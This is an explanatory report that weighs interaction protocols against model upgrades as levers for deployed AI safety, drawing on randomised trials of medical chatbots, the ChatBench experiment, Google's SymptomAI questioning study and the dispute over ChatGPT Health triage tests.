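# Interaction protocols and model upgrades: which does more for the safety of deployed AI?

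## What is an interaction protocol, and how can its effect be compared with a model's?

An interaction protocol is a set of rules for who says, sees or does what, and when, as a person and an AI work on a decision. For example, a hospital might require doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they look at the AI's, or a health website might require its chatbot to ask about symptoms before it advises. Much everyday use of AI is open chat, which follows no set procedure. People choose what to ask and what to mention, and stop when they think they have their answer.

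This report examines the claim that the protocol does more than the model for the safety of deployed AI. Safety here means how rarely and how mildly an AI causes harm in actual use. A model's score when researchers test it alone can be a poor guide to safety. In the trial *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, chatbots alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. An AI company has to choose between spending on training and spending on the design of the conversation. A hospital or law firm can pay for the newest model or for the staff time that a stricter procedure takes, and a regulator needs to know whether testing models is enough. However, protocols slow people down, and people skip steps.

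Safety engineers have long assessed how a component will be used as well as the component itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, call this "downstream" safety. For example, engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. Work on the most advanced AI models is mostly "upstream", concerned with what a model could do in any setting, such as explaining how to make a bomb. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the best-known downstream argument for language models in *AI safety is not a model property*. They point out that a phishing email reads like any other email, so a model cannot identify a fraudster from the request alone.

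Their essay is mainly about misuse, though. It explicitly excludes overreliance (following wrong AI advice) in law and medicine, and they thought studying models made sense for those harms. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), rejects blanket statements in either direction and places some safety measures in the model and others in the system or the setting. The claim about everyday decisions therefore needs separate evidence.

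### Three layers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "I've had a terrible headache since this morning, what should I take?" Three things could change the outcome.

The developer could replace the trained model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as its trained parameters and architecture. After the upgrade, the person types the same sentence into the same box, and a more capable model replies. The reply may draw on more knowledge about headaches or contain a better-worded warning.

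The developer could also keep the model and change the system around it, which is the software that determines the model's input or how its calls are combined. The software might fetch the current medical guidance on headaches and give it to the model, or run the question five times and compare the replies, while the person still does nothing differently.

A new protocol changes the person's part in the conversation. Before giving any advice, the chatbot asks how quickly the pain came on and whether there is fever, a stiff neck or weakness on one side. If the pain reached its worst within a minute, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain, the chat closes and a nurse takes over. The model may be the same as before, but it now receives a fact the person would not have thought to mention.

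Lawmakers usually draw one line, between model and system, where this scheme has two. Under the text of the EU's AI Act in *AI Act Documents*, a model needs further components, "such as for example a user interface", to become a system. Sun and colleagues also count the interface as part of the system, so a protocol in the interface would belong to the system. Where the line falls can determine who is liable. Sun and colleagues cite a Chinese court that convicted the developers of the AlienChat application of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the application had elicited the behaviour.

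These categories also overlap in practice. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message, is part of the software, but it can impose a protocol. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mode that uses custom system instructions to give students who switch it on guiding questions and hints instead of a finished answer. OpenAI accepted some inconsistency between conversations so that it could revise the instructions quickly, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. After such training, the same behaviour would count as a property of the model, and anyone who compared the old model with the new one would credit the upgrade with a gain that the protocol had first produced.

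A company can also apply a set of rules to only some users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes how the company automatically gives anyone it estimates to be under 18 a version with stronger protections.

### Four kinds of protocol

Four kinds recur in the research:

- A forced question sequence makes the AI or the person go through set questions before an answer is given. The chatbot that must ask about the onset of a headache is an example.
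- A checklist is a fixed list of items that someone must confirm before work goes on. A lawyer might have to confirm that every case in an AI-drafted brief exists.
- A decision aid presents options, risks or scores in a structured way, to inform a choice that a person makes. A loan officer might see an applicant's risk score together with the reasons for it.
- A handoff rule settles when a case passes from AI to human, from human to AI, or from one person to another. In the MASAI mammography trial, which Heydari (2026), in *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems*, discusses, AI helped to determine whether one radiologist or two would read an examination.

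Real procedures often combine several of these, and some rules fit none of them neatly, such as the rule that a doctor must commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) studies that sort of rule as a "human-AI collaboration protocol", which it treats as a type of interaction protocol specific to work settings. The concept also includes what developers optimised the AI for, so it cuts across the three layers.

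### How to express an effect

The most reliable way to measure an effect is a randomised trial. Researchers assign people to groups at random so that, apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in what the researchers changed. If everyone uses the same model, but half use open chat and half follow a protocol, the difference in results is the effect of the protocol with that model.

Suppose 50% of people decide correctly in open chat and 65% do with the protocol. The gain is 15 percentage points, or a relative increase of 30%, because 15 is 30% of 50. Medical journals often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of being right are the number right divided by the number wrong, so they rise from 50/50, or 1, to 65/35, or 1.86, and the odds ratio is 1.86. This is often misread as 86% more correct decisions. The share of remaining error removed is the gain in points divided by the gap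 between the starting score and 100%, which here is 15 out of 50, or 30%.

For safety, the share of errors removed is often the most useful measure, because the harm comes from the errors that remain. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95%, for example, adds only five points but removes half of all errors.

### A two-by-two example

To compare a model with a protocol, researchers need a factorial experiment, one that varies both at once. The figures below are invented and show the percentage of people who reach a correct decision.

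| | Open chat | Protocol | Effect of the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| New model | 56% | 80% | 24 points |
| Effect of the model | 6 points | 15 points | |

The new model adds 6 points in open chat (56 minus 50) and 15 under the protocol (80 minus 65). The protocol adds 15 points with the old model and 24 with the new one. The interaction is how much the effect of one change depends on whether the other is also made, which here is 9 points (15 minus 6, or 24 minus 15). In this example, the new model knows more, but it can use more of that extra knowledge under the protocol because people in open chat do not give it what it needs.

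How much the protocol and the model upgrade each add depends on what a clinic already has. For a clinic with neither, the protocol adds 15 points and the upgrade adds 6. For a clinic that already follows the protocol but still has the old model, the upgrade adds 15. Credit for the full 30-point gain from the worst cell to the best therefore depends on the order of the changes. If the upgrade comes first, it gets 6 points and the protocol gets 24. If the protocol comes first, each gets 15. The order matters because nine of the 30 points appear only when both changes are in place. Averaging the two orders gives the upgrade 10.5 points and the protocol 19.5, but this is only a convention.

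Two of the effects in the table are equal in points, and the choice of measure breaks the tie in opposite directions:

| Change | Points | Relative rise | Odds ratio | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol added, old model (50% to 65%) | 15 | 30% | 1.86 | 30% |
| Model upgraded, under the protocol (65% to 80%) | 15 | 23% | 2.15 | 43% |

The result depends even more on which models and protocols are compared. If the top row showed a much older model, with which 20% of people decide correctly in open chat, the upgrade would add 36 points there, more than the protocol adds with the new model. So we can't say which is the "main lever" without specifying the models and protocols.

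A real experiment of this form suggests the opposite of the invented one. In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) recruited 650 people to answer test questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with a chatbot's help. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b, both 2024 models, and either to go straight to the AI or to answer on their own first. In physics, people with GPT-4o got 84% right in either order. People with Llama got 67% when they went straight to the AI and 73% when they answered first. Using GPT-4o instead of Llama therefore raised scores by 17 points among people who went straight to the AI and by 11 among those who answered first. Answering first made no difference with GPT-4o and added 6 points with Llama, which chance could easily explain because both Llama figures have standard errors of about four points.

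This result does not necessarily mean that the model matters more in general, because the two models were very different and the rule was mild. The researchers used the rule partly to record people's unaided answers. They also tried GPT-4o-mini in a pilot, but dropped it because its results did not differ significantly from GPT-4o's. Had the study compared those two models, the upgrade would have appeared to make almost no difference.

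ChatBench shows that a gap between models can shrink once people are involved. The two models' average scores were 25 points apart when they worked alone and answered in their own words. The gap fell to 9 points among people who went straight to the AI and to 5 among those who answered first themselves. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, adjusting for question difficulty and each person's ability. They estimated that the models scored 71% and 39% alone and improved their users' scores by 24 and 16 points, though the margins of uncertainty for the two improvements overlapped.

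Even when a model is tested alone, its score depends on the test procedure. GPT-4o answered 49% of high-school mathematics questions correctly when Chang and colleagues gave it some worked examples and made it reply with a single letter, and 85% when they let it write freely.

The order of accounting matters in real experiments as well as in invented tables. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024), 1,893 people tried to reproduce a picture with an image generator, either DALL-E 2 or its successor, DALL-E 3. People with the newer model came closer. The researchers then ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3 and found that the model by itself accounted for 51% of the gain. The other 49% came from people changing how they wrote prompts, by trial and error and without any protocol. This calculation counts the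 upgrade first, and counting the change in prompts first could give different shares. A third group used DALL-E 3 with software that rewrote their prompts without telling them. This change to the system around the model reduced the gain by 58%.

### Why the comparison is hard

Few studies vary both the protocol and the model. *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., some of whom worked in pairs under a set protocol while others used AI however they chose. Everyone used Microsoft Copilot, so the experiment can't show what a better model would have done. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes a trial with more than 1,000 students that varied two other factors, access to ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning. Comparing separate studies is a weak substitute, because the tasks and the people differ along with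 the model. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) recommends that researchers account for model capability, task difficulty, computing resources and human contributions before they attribute a gain to how work is organised.

The studies also measure different outcomes. The Gap experiment used an AI to grade documents, Jahani and colleagues measured how similar images were, and ChatBench counted correct answers. There is no fixed way to convert a ten-point difference on one of these scales into points on another.

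Then there is the problem that people change with use. A doctor may trust an alert in the first week and click it away by the tenth, or may stop checking it at all. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They separate four effects at any given moment:

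- The global effect compares people who have had assistance all along with people who have never had it.
- The immediate effect is what assistance does for someone who receives it for the first time.
- The habituation effect compares long-term users with first-time users, both with assistance.
- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost assistance with people who never had it. A negative value means that they have lost skill.

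The global effect is the sum of the immediate effect and the habituation effect. If an alert improves decisions by 8 points at first use and habituation worsens them by 10 (these figures are also invented), the tool makes decisions 2 points worse overall, but a one-day experiment would have shown an improvement.

Some trials randomise each decision, so the same doctor gets help with one patient and none with the next. Wang and Baiocchi show that this generally gives a biased estimate of the global effect if behaviour changes with exposure. The tool has already influenced the doctor's unassisted decisions, and the doctor makes the assisted ones with less exposure than full deployment would bring. They propose always assisting some people, never assisting others, and having the rest start or stop at staggered times. This removes the bias but makes the estimates noisier or requires more participants.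 Their mathematical analysis covers a fixed algorithm that gives a single recommendation, which excludes most chatbots, though they expect the same concerns to apply there.

Habituation can also make a protocol more effective. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined 74 studies of people with AI advice and found that most lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. Short experiments may therefore underestimate what people and AI can do together, although the paper calls for experiments that vary learning directly. What people retain seems to depend on the form of the help. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reanalysed data on 221 people who had received plain advice, advice with a confidence score, or feedback on each case, and found that their later accuracy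 without AI differed according to which kind of help they had received.

A comparison against unaided people can mislead for the same reason. In one of Heydari's examples, assisted performance falls from 90 to 85 while unaided performance falls from 80 to 70. The advantage of assistance grows from 10 points to 15, even though people perform worse both with and without it.

Better models may change which protocol is best. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that if AI keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the best protocol eventually leaves the person out of the decision.

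Finally, accuracy is only a stand-in for harm. Sending someone with a tension headache to hospital and telling someone with a brain bleed to lie down each count as one error, although the second is far more dangerous. Lending has a milder version of the problem. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), a researcher describes an experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the reasons behind an algorithm's recommendation. Human-AI teamwork reduced wrongful rejections of qualified borrowers without a significant rise in risky approvals. A single accuracy figure would have hidden which error became rarer, and rejected borrowers and lenders would weigh the two errors differently. In medicine there is a further step between the measurement and the harm, because the doctor sees the alert but the outcome that matters is the patient's, as Wang and Baiocchi note.

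## Why do people with an accurate chatbot still choose badly about their health?

Many people ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they decide whether to see a doctor. In a survey that *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites, 41% of those who used AI for health information said this was a major reason they used it.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested how well chatbots help people make medical decisions. They gave each of 1,298 UK adults one or two of ten written scenarios and asked them to respond as if the illness were their own. One scenario describes a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the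 medical conditions behind their choice.

Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers counted a participant's answer as correct if it included at least one condition from that list.

Three of the four randomly assigned groups used a chatbot in open chat, running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people meant a search engine or a trusted website, usually the NHS's. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave each model the full text of the scenarios and asked it the same two questions directly.

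| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| Average of the three models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using any of the three | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

People with a chatbot were at least 12 points worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing what to do. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

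The choice of model made little difference to what people decided to do. On their own, GPT-4o chose the right course of action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3, but neither model's users differed significantly from the control group. In ChatBench, by contrast, part of the gap between a strong and a weak model remained when people used them.

### Where the right answer gets lost

The chatbot might never mention a relevant condition, or it might mention one that the person then leaves out of the final answer. To tell these apart, the researchers searched the conversations for conditions on the doctors' list and found that GPT-4o had mentioned at least one in 65.7% of cases.

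The researchers reported that none of the three groups scored above 34.5% on the final answers, but they showed GPT-4o's own score only in a graph. GPT-4o's users probably scored close to 34.5%, because they named more relevant conditions on average than the other two groups.

| Step | GPT-4o | Share kept from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| The model names a relevant condition when it has the full scenario | 94.7% | |
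| The model mentions one in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 69% |
| The user names one in the final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 53% |

Suppose an upgrade replaced GPT-4o with a model that named a relevant condition every time it had the full scenario. If conversations still lost the same share of correct answers at each step, the new model would mention a relevant condition to 69.4% of users, and 36.4% of users would name one, about two percentage points more than with GPT-4o.

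Changes to the conversation have more room to help. If GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition to users as often as it did when tested alone, and the same share of users who saw one went on to name it, about 50% of users would name a relevant condition, a gain of 15 points. If GPT-4o instead mentioned relevant conditions only as often as it did with users, but every user who saw one named it, the figure would rise by 31 points to 65.7%.

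The two-point estimate assumes that both losses would stay in proportion whatever the model. That might not hold for a newer model, which could ask how suddenly the headache began, and so get the facts it needs, or explain its advice more clearly. Users would then gain from a model upgrade, but for reasons that have little to do with medical knowledge.

The table's breakdown into steps is also only approximate. Some users may have named a condition that the chatbot never mentioned, since nearly half of the control group managed this without a chatbot. The models alone could also list any number of conditions, while users listed 1.33 on average, so the models may have had more chances of a match.

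The same calculation fails for the course of action. GPT-4o alone was wrong in more than a third of cases, so there was more room for better medical judgement to help. If users lost the same proportion of every model's accuracy, a perfect model would improve their choices by about 24 points. But by the same assumption, only a third of Llama 3's users would have chosen correctly, and they actually did about as well as everyone else. One explanation is that people relied largely on their own judgement about where to go, in which case a better model would help only if it changed their minds.

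### What happened in the conversations

The researchers read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out some necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One person with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

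A single detail could change the chatbot's advice. Two people described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly told that person to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Doctors interview their patients partly because patients may not know which symptoms matter.

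The models also made mistakes unrelated to missing information. One reply focused on Saudi Arabia, a minor detail in the user's message. In another conversation, the model recommended part of an American phone number and then the Australian emergency number.

When a chatbot mentioned a relevant condition, the user still had to pick it out. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions users named, 38.7% were on it, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. A model that made fewer wrong suggestions might help users even if they became no better at judging what they read.

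Several users made the chatbot's task harder by asking mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. One person withheld information to test the chatbot's suggestions against it later. Another trusted the advice because the AI "seemed pretty confident". Other users noticed a mistake and redirected the conversation, including one with kidney pain whose symptoms Llama 3 had at first misread.

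### Exams and simulated patients

An AI company could avoid the cost of recruiting people if a cheaper test predicted these failures. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the conditions in their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a standard set of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually reached the pass mark of about 60%, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

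The second test replaced the human participants with GPT-4o, which received a scenario and instructions to play a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the real users. Their results were also far more uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted the scenarios in which real people struggled to choose a course of action, and did not predict at all those in which real people struggled to name a condition.

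This was one way of simulating patients, using one 2024 model, and a better simulation might match real users more closely. But a company that relied on either test would have expected much better results than real users got.

### Would newer models do better?

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests, but say it is unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap between test scores and users' results would grow.

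Some later evidence suggests that the first loss persists. TechTarget reports on a study that tested AI models on 29 published clinical cases. GPT-5 and Grok 4 scored highest, at 78%. According to the study's lead author, Arya Rao, the models did well at a final diagnosis from complete data but struggled at the start of a case, when information was still missing. However, the models worked from written cases, so the study didn't test how well they would draw information out of a patient.

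Another objection is that the participants used general-purpose models, whereas a medical product could be instructed to question the patient first. Kerstin Denecke of the Bern University of Applied Sciences told heise online that a specialised medical chatbot should take a structured history. The trial's results still hold for open chat, but they are weaker evidence about chatbots in general. If a set of questions can recover most of the lost information, the poor results came partly from the lack of a protocol.

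The participants were also not ill. They read about symptoms, received £2.25 for taking part and had nothing at stake. A frightened person might describe the symptoms more fully, or might panic and leave out more. Unlike real patients, the participants had all the relevant facts in front of them in writing, but they still left some out.

Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the comparison with the models alone was somewhat misleading, because people with relevant expertise had probably written the queries. Doctors did prepare the descriptions given to the models, so 94.9% is what the models achieve when someone else has already collected and organised the facts. The researchers also added the tests of the models alone after registering their plan for the trial. Neither point affects the comparison with the control group, which was part of the original design and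 shows that people did no better with a chatbot than without one.

A larger randomised trial with newer models ran in China from late April to the start of July 2025. Its 6,360 participants used either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 and r1. The trial's registration, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives no results.

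The Chinese trial also used a different protocol. Before using the assigned tool, each participant read one of 48 cases, guessed at up to three causes and chose how soon to seek care. They answered again afterwards. Comparing the two sets of answers shows whose mind the AI changed, and whether for the better, but people at home rarely write down a guess first. The researchers also planned to exclude DeepSeek users who finished in under six minutes and search-engine users who finished in under three. If hasty people make worse decisions, the stricter limit could make DeepSeek look more helpful than it is.

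### The test is also a protocol

The rules of a test can change how well a chatbot appears to do, as with GPT-4o's mathematics scores in ChatBench. Another example is a dispute over ChatGPT Health, the consumer health service OpenAI launched in January 2026.

Days after the launch, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ChatGPT Health judged the urgency of 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and gender. ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. The researchers told it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first.

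The result that drew most attention was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses), meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. The 64 responses came from four written cases covering only two illnesses, with each illness described once with test results and once without. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for the other five. The researchers also tested stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 of those responses. Across all six illnesses, the under-triage rate was 17%.

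According to Pulse, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health. The journal's referees had raised similar concerns about the prompts and the requirement to answer with a letter. Ramaswamy and colleagues answered that their descriptions were complete and well organised, so real conversations would probably go no better and the error rate was likely a lower bound.

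Their own data give some reason to doubt this. ChatGPT Health was much more accurate overall when it was given test results, but not for ketoacidosis. It sent the ketoacidosis patient to the emergency department all 16 times without test results, and made all five of its errors when it had them. Some of the wrong replies described the patient's readings as reassuring.

In the first study of *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 17 new scenarios, either with the original test's rules or as ordinary messages from a patient. The models scored 6.4 points higher with the ordinary messages. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Two Claude models were right every time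 in both formats.

However, the first study had changed several things at once, and its scenarios were not the original ones. For the second study, the researchers rewrote the 60 original cases in a patient's words without adding or removing facts, and a doctor checked the rewrites. Six models then answered in four formats. Two AI judges converted each free-text answer into a letter based on its main recommendation.

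| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Under-triage, the four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time the models did worst when the case was in the patient's words and the answer was free text. On the four emergency cases, the rate of under-triage ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format, even though the six models and the medical facts stayed the same.

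The free-text errors were milder than the 50% figure suggests, because the judges scored every one of them as C. In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically advised the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. Across all 60 cases, 60% of free-text answers made seeking more urgent care depend on something the model did not yet know, which a single letter can't express. But such advice puts more responsibility on the patient, who has to take the reading and act on it, and the Oxford trial gives little reason to assume that everyone will.

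The format could also change how much a model upgrade appeared to help. GPT-5.4 scored 7.5 points higher than GPT-5.3 Instant when the models gave free-text answers to the patient's words, but about one point lower under the original rules. Each model answered each case only twice, so some of this could be chance. Within any one format, the best of the six models scored 5 to 9 points above the worst, while changing the format moved a single model's score by 4 to 13 points. The models were released around the same time, so these figures don't show what a larger upgrade would do.

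The 51.6% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, because it rests on two illnesses and the rate changes with the format. Doctors may also disagree about whether the asthma cases required the emergency department, since the doctor who reviewed a sample of answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think they did. But their study is not evidence that ChatGPT Health handles these cases well, because it was not available in their region and they could not test it. In 28 of 32 responses in January 2026, ChatGPT Health advised patients with worsening asthma to wait a day or two to see a doctor. The other models mostly did better under the same rules.

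Another finding from Ramaswamy and colleagues has held up better. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation in 13% of responses when the message mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3% when it did not. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Claude Opus's advice varied in the emergency cases too, particularly when the message contained such a remark. A patient could easily include one without realising that it might affect the advice.

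Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew the general claim, made in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation rescues the models' performance. They still maintain that the format affects the measured error rate. They can't say how much of the effect comes from different advice and how much from different scoring, because each format produced a new answer.

None of the four formats let the patient reply, although 37% of the free-text answers contained a direct question. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which the model can ask questions and receive scripted answers. *CARE-Bench* partly addresses this by accepting a well-chosen question as the correct response when a case lacks necessary information.

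## Does it help if the AI must ask questions before it answers?

In the Oxford trial, people left out facts that the chatbot needed. Doctors avoid this problem by asking when a symptom began, how bad it is and what makes it better or worse. A developer can make a chatbot do the same with a page of instructions. The model stays the same, so a randomised experiment can measure what the questions add.

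Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, describe an experiment of this kind at Google. From June 2025 to April 2026, they invited American users of the Fitbit health-tracking app to discuss their own symptoms with a chatbot, and 13,917 people completed a conversation. Everyone used the same model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of its instructions:

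- **Open chat.** The model responded as it normally would, kept to health topics and gave a list of possible conditions.
- **Fixed clinical questions.** The model worked through a set list of the questions that medical students learn to ask.
- **Flexible clinical questions.** The model had to find out the same facts, but it chose the wording and could skip whatever was irrelevant.
- **Free questioning with running diagnoses.** The model decided what to ask, and gave its five best guesses after every reply.
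- **Free questioning with a final diagnosis only.** The model decided what to ask and kept its guesses to the end.

The four questioning versions asked at most two questions at a time, and most had a limit of six turns.

To check the AI's accuracy, the researchers asked participants, either straight after the chat or two weeks later, what a health professional had diagnosed. Of the 13,917 participants, 1,228 gave a usable answer, and three family doctors reviewed 517 of these cases. The AI's list counted as accurate if the reported diagnosis was among its first five entries.

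| Version | Accuracy | p-value against open chat |
|---|---|---|
| Open chat | about 47% (inferred, see below) | |
| Fixed clinical questions | 77.51% for the two clinical versions together | 0.003 |
| Flexible clinical questions | | below 0.001 |
| Free questioning, running diagnoses | 72.07% for the two free versions together | 0.003 |
| Free questioning, final diagnosis only | | 0.022 |

All four questioning versions did better than open chat, with p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two versions being compared were equally good.

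Breda and colleagues report an average gain of 27.57%, but do not say whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. The four questioning versions averaged about 74.8%, so open chat scored about 58.6% if the gain is relative, or about 47.2% if it is in percentage points.

The p-values fit the second reading better. If open chat had scored 58.6%, the free-questioning versions would have been about 13 points ahead. With roughly 100 reviewed conversations per version, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 20, too often to match p-values of 0.003 and 0.022. A score of 47.2% matches them reasonably well if only about 40 open chats were compared, which is plausible because some open chats ended without a list of diagnoses to score. But a score based on 40 conversations has a standard error of about eight points, so the true gain could be well above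 or below 28 points.

Taken at face value, the questions removed about half of the errors that open chat made.

### Scripted and free questions

The two clinical versions scored 5.4 points higher than the two free ones, but chance could easily explain the difference (p = 0.235). If free questioning is about as good, the gain came mainly from having the model lead the conversation, and less from the particular questions it asked. Developers could then tell the model to find out what it needs to know, without having doctors write a script for every kind of complaint. The same approach might work in fields that have no equivalent of the medical history.

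Letting the model choose its own questions would also make the gain harder to credit to the protocol alone. A fixed script contains medical knowledge, but instructions that only require the model to ask questions rely on the model's own knowledge, for example that the speed of onset matters for a headache. A weaker model might need the script, while a stronger one might ask better questions than the script contains.

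However, the experiment was too small to show that the two approaches are equal. The results are compatible with anything from a lead of about 3 points for free questioning to a lead of about 14 points for the clinical questions. A hospital or regulator can also read a script in advance and check that it covers the danger signs, an advantage that accuracy scores don't measure.

A plain form may even be enough. In a separate part of the research, 1,509 recently diagnosed people filled in a questionnaire about how their illness had begun. Gemini read the answers, and its first five guesses included the diagnosis in 77.7% of cases, according to an AI rater that the researchers had checked against their doctors. The same rater put the figure for the Fitbit conversations at 72.6% across all five versions. The two groups had different illnesses, so the five-point difference is weak evidence about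 whether forms or chats work better, but the model did well without asking any questions itself.

How the AI asks its questions may matter too. Breda and colleagues include a conversation that their doctors rated as poor, which the user began with the single word "Fatigue". The chatbot replied with four bullet points of questions, and the user answered "Headache". After another long list of questions about the headache, the user said only that the fatigue had lasted about a year and sometimes interfered with daily life. The chatbot then gave general advice about sleep and diet, though the user had Hashimoto's disease, a thyroid disorder. In a conversation that the doctors rated highly, the chatbot asked one to three short questions at a time, the user answered nearly all of them, and a urinary tract infection came first on the list.

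### What else differed between the versions

The open-chat version had other disadvantages besides the lack of questions. Only in the questioning versions was the model instructed to list exactly five diagnoses, and the measure counted the first five, so an open chat that named two conditions had fewer chances to be right. In the questioning versions, the model was also instructed to act as an expert diagnostician or a highly skilled medical assistant, and in the free-questioning ones, to prefer specific explanations to common ones. The 28 points are therefore the combined effect of the questions and these other instructions. To isolate the effect of the questions, the researchers would have needed a sixth version with an identically worded request for five diagnoses but no interview.

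Another bias probably favoured open chat. Before the doctors reviewed the conversations, the researchers used Gemini to remove those with too little information for any medical assessment. If open chat produced more of these, as one would expect, the comparison left out some of open chat's worst failures.

The diagnoses are uncertain because participants reported them from memory. Some may have misunderstood their doctor or given a diagnosis that later changed. Such random errors would affect all five versions and make the difference between them look smaller. It would be a bigger problem if some participants already knew their diagnosis when they opened the chat, because the clinical versions asked about existing medical conditions and participants may sometimes have told them the diagnosis.

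Fewer than 9% of participants reported a diagnosis. Breda and colleagues found only small differences in age, gender and type of illness between them and the rest. But people who had seen a health professional may have had more serious or more clear-cut problems than people who waited for their symptoms to pass, and the study can't show how well the questions worked for those who waited.

### What a better model would have added

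The researchers chose Gemini 2.0 Flash because it replied quickly and was new when the study started, but it was old by the time the study ended. They later removed the original diagnoses from the saved conversations and asked newer and larger Gemini models for new lists of diagnoses. Accuracy improved consistently but only slightly.

This fits the rough calculation from the Oxford trial, in which perfect medical knowledge added only about two points. Once the conversation is over, a better model can do little to improve the result. A newer model could also help by conducting a better interview, but the test didn't measure this because none of the newer models conducted one. Breda and colleagues write that all major consumer chatbots leave the user in charge of the conversation, but a newer model that asks good questions unprompted would raise the open-chat score, so a protocol would add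 less.

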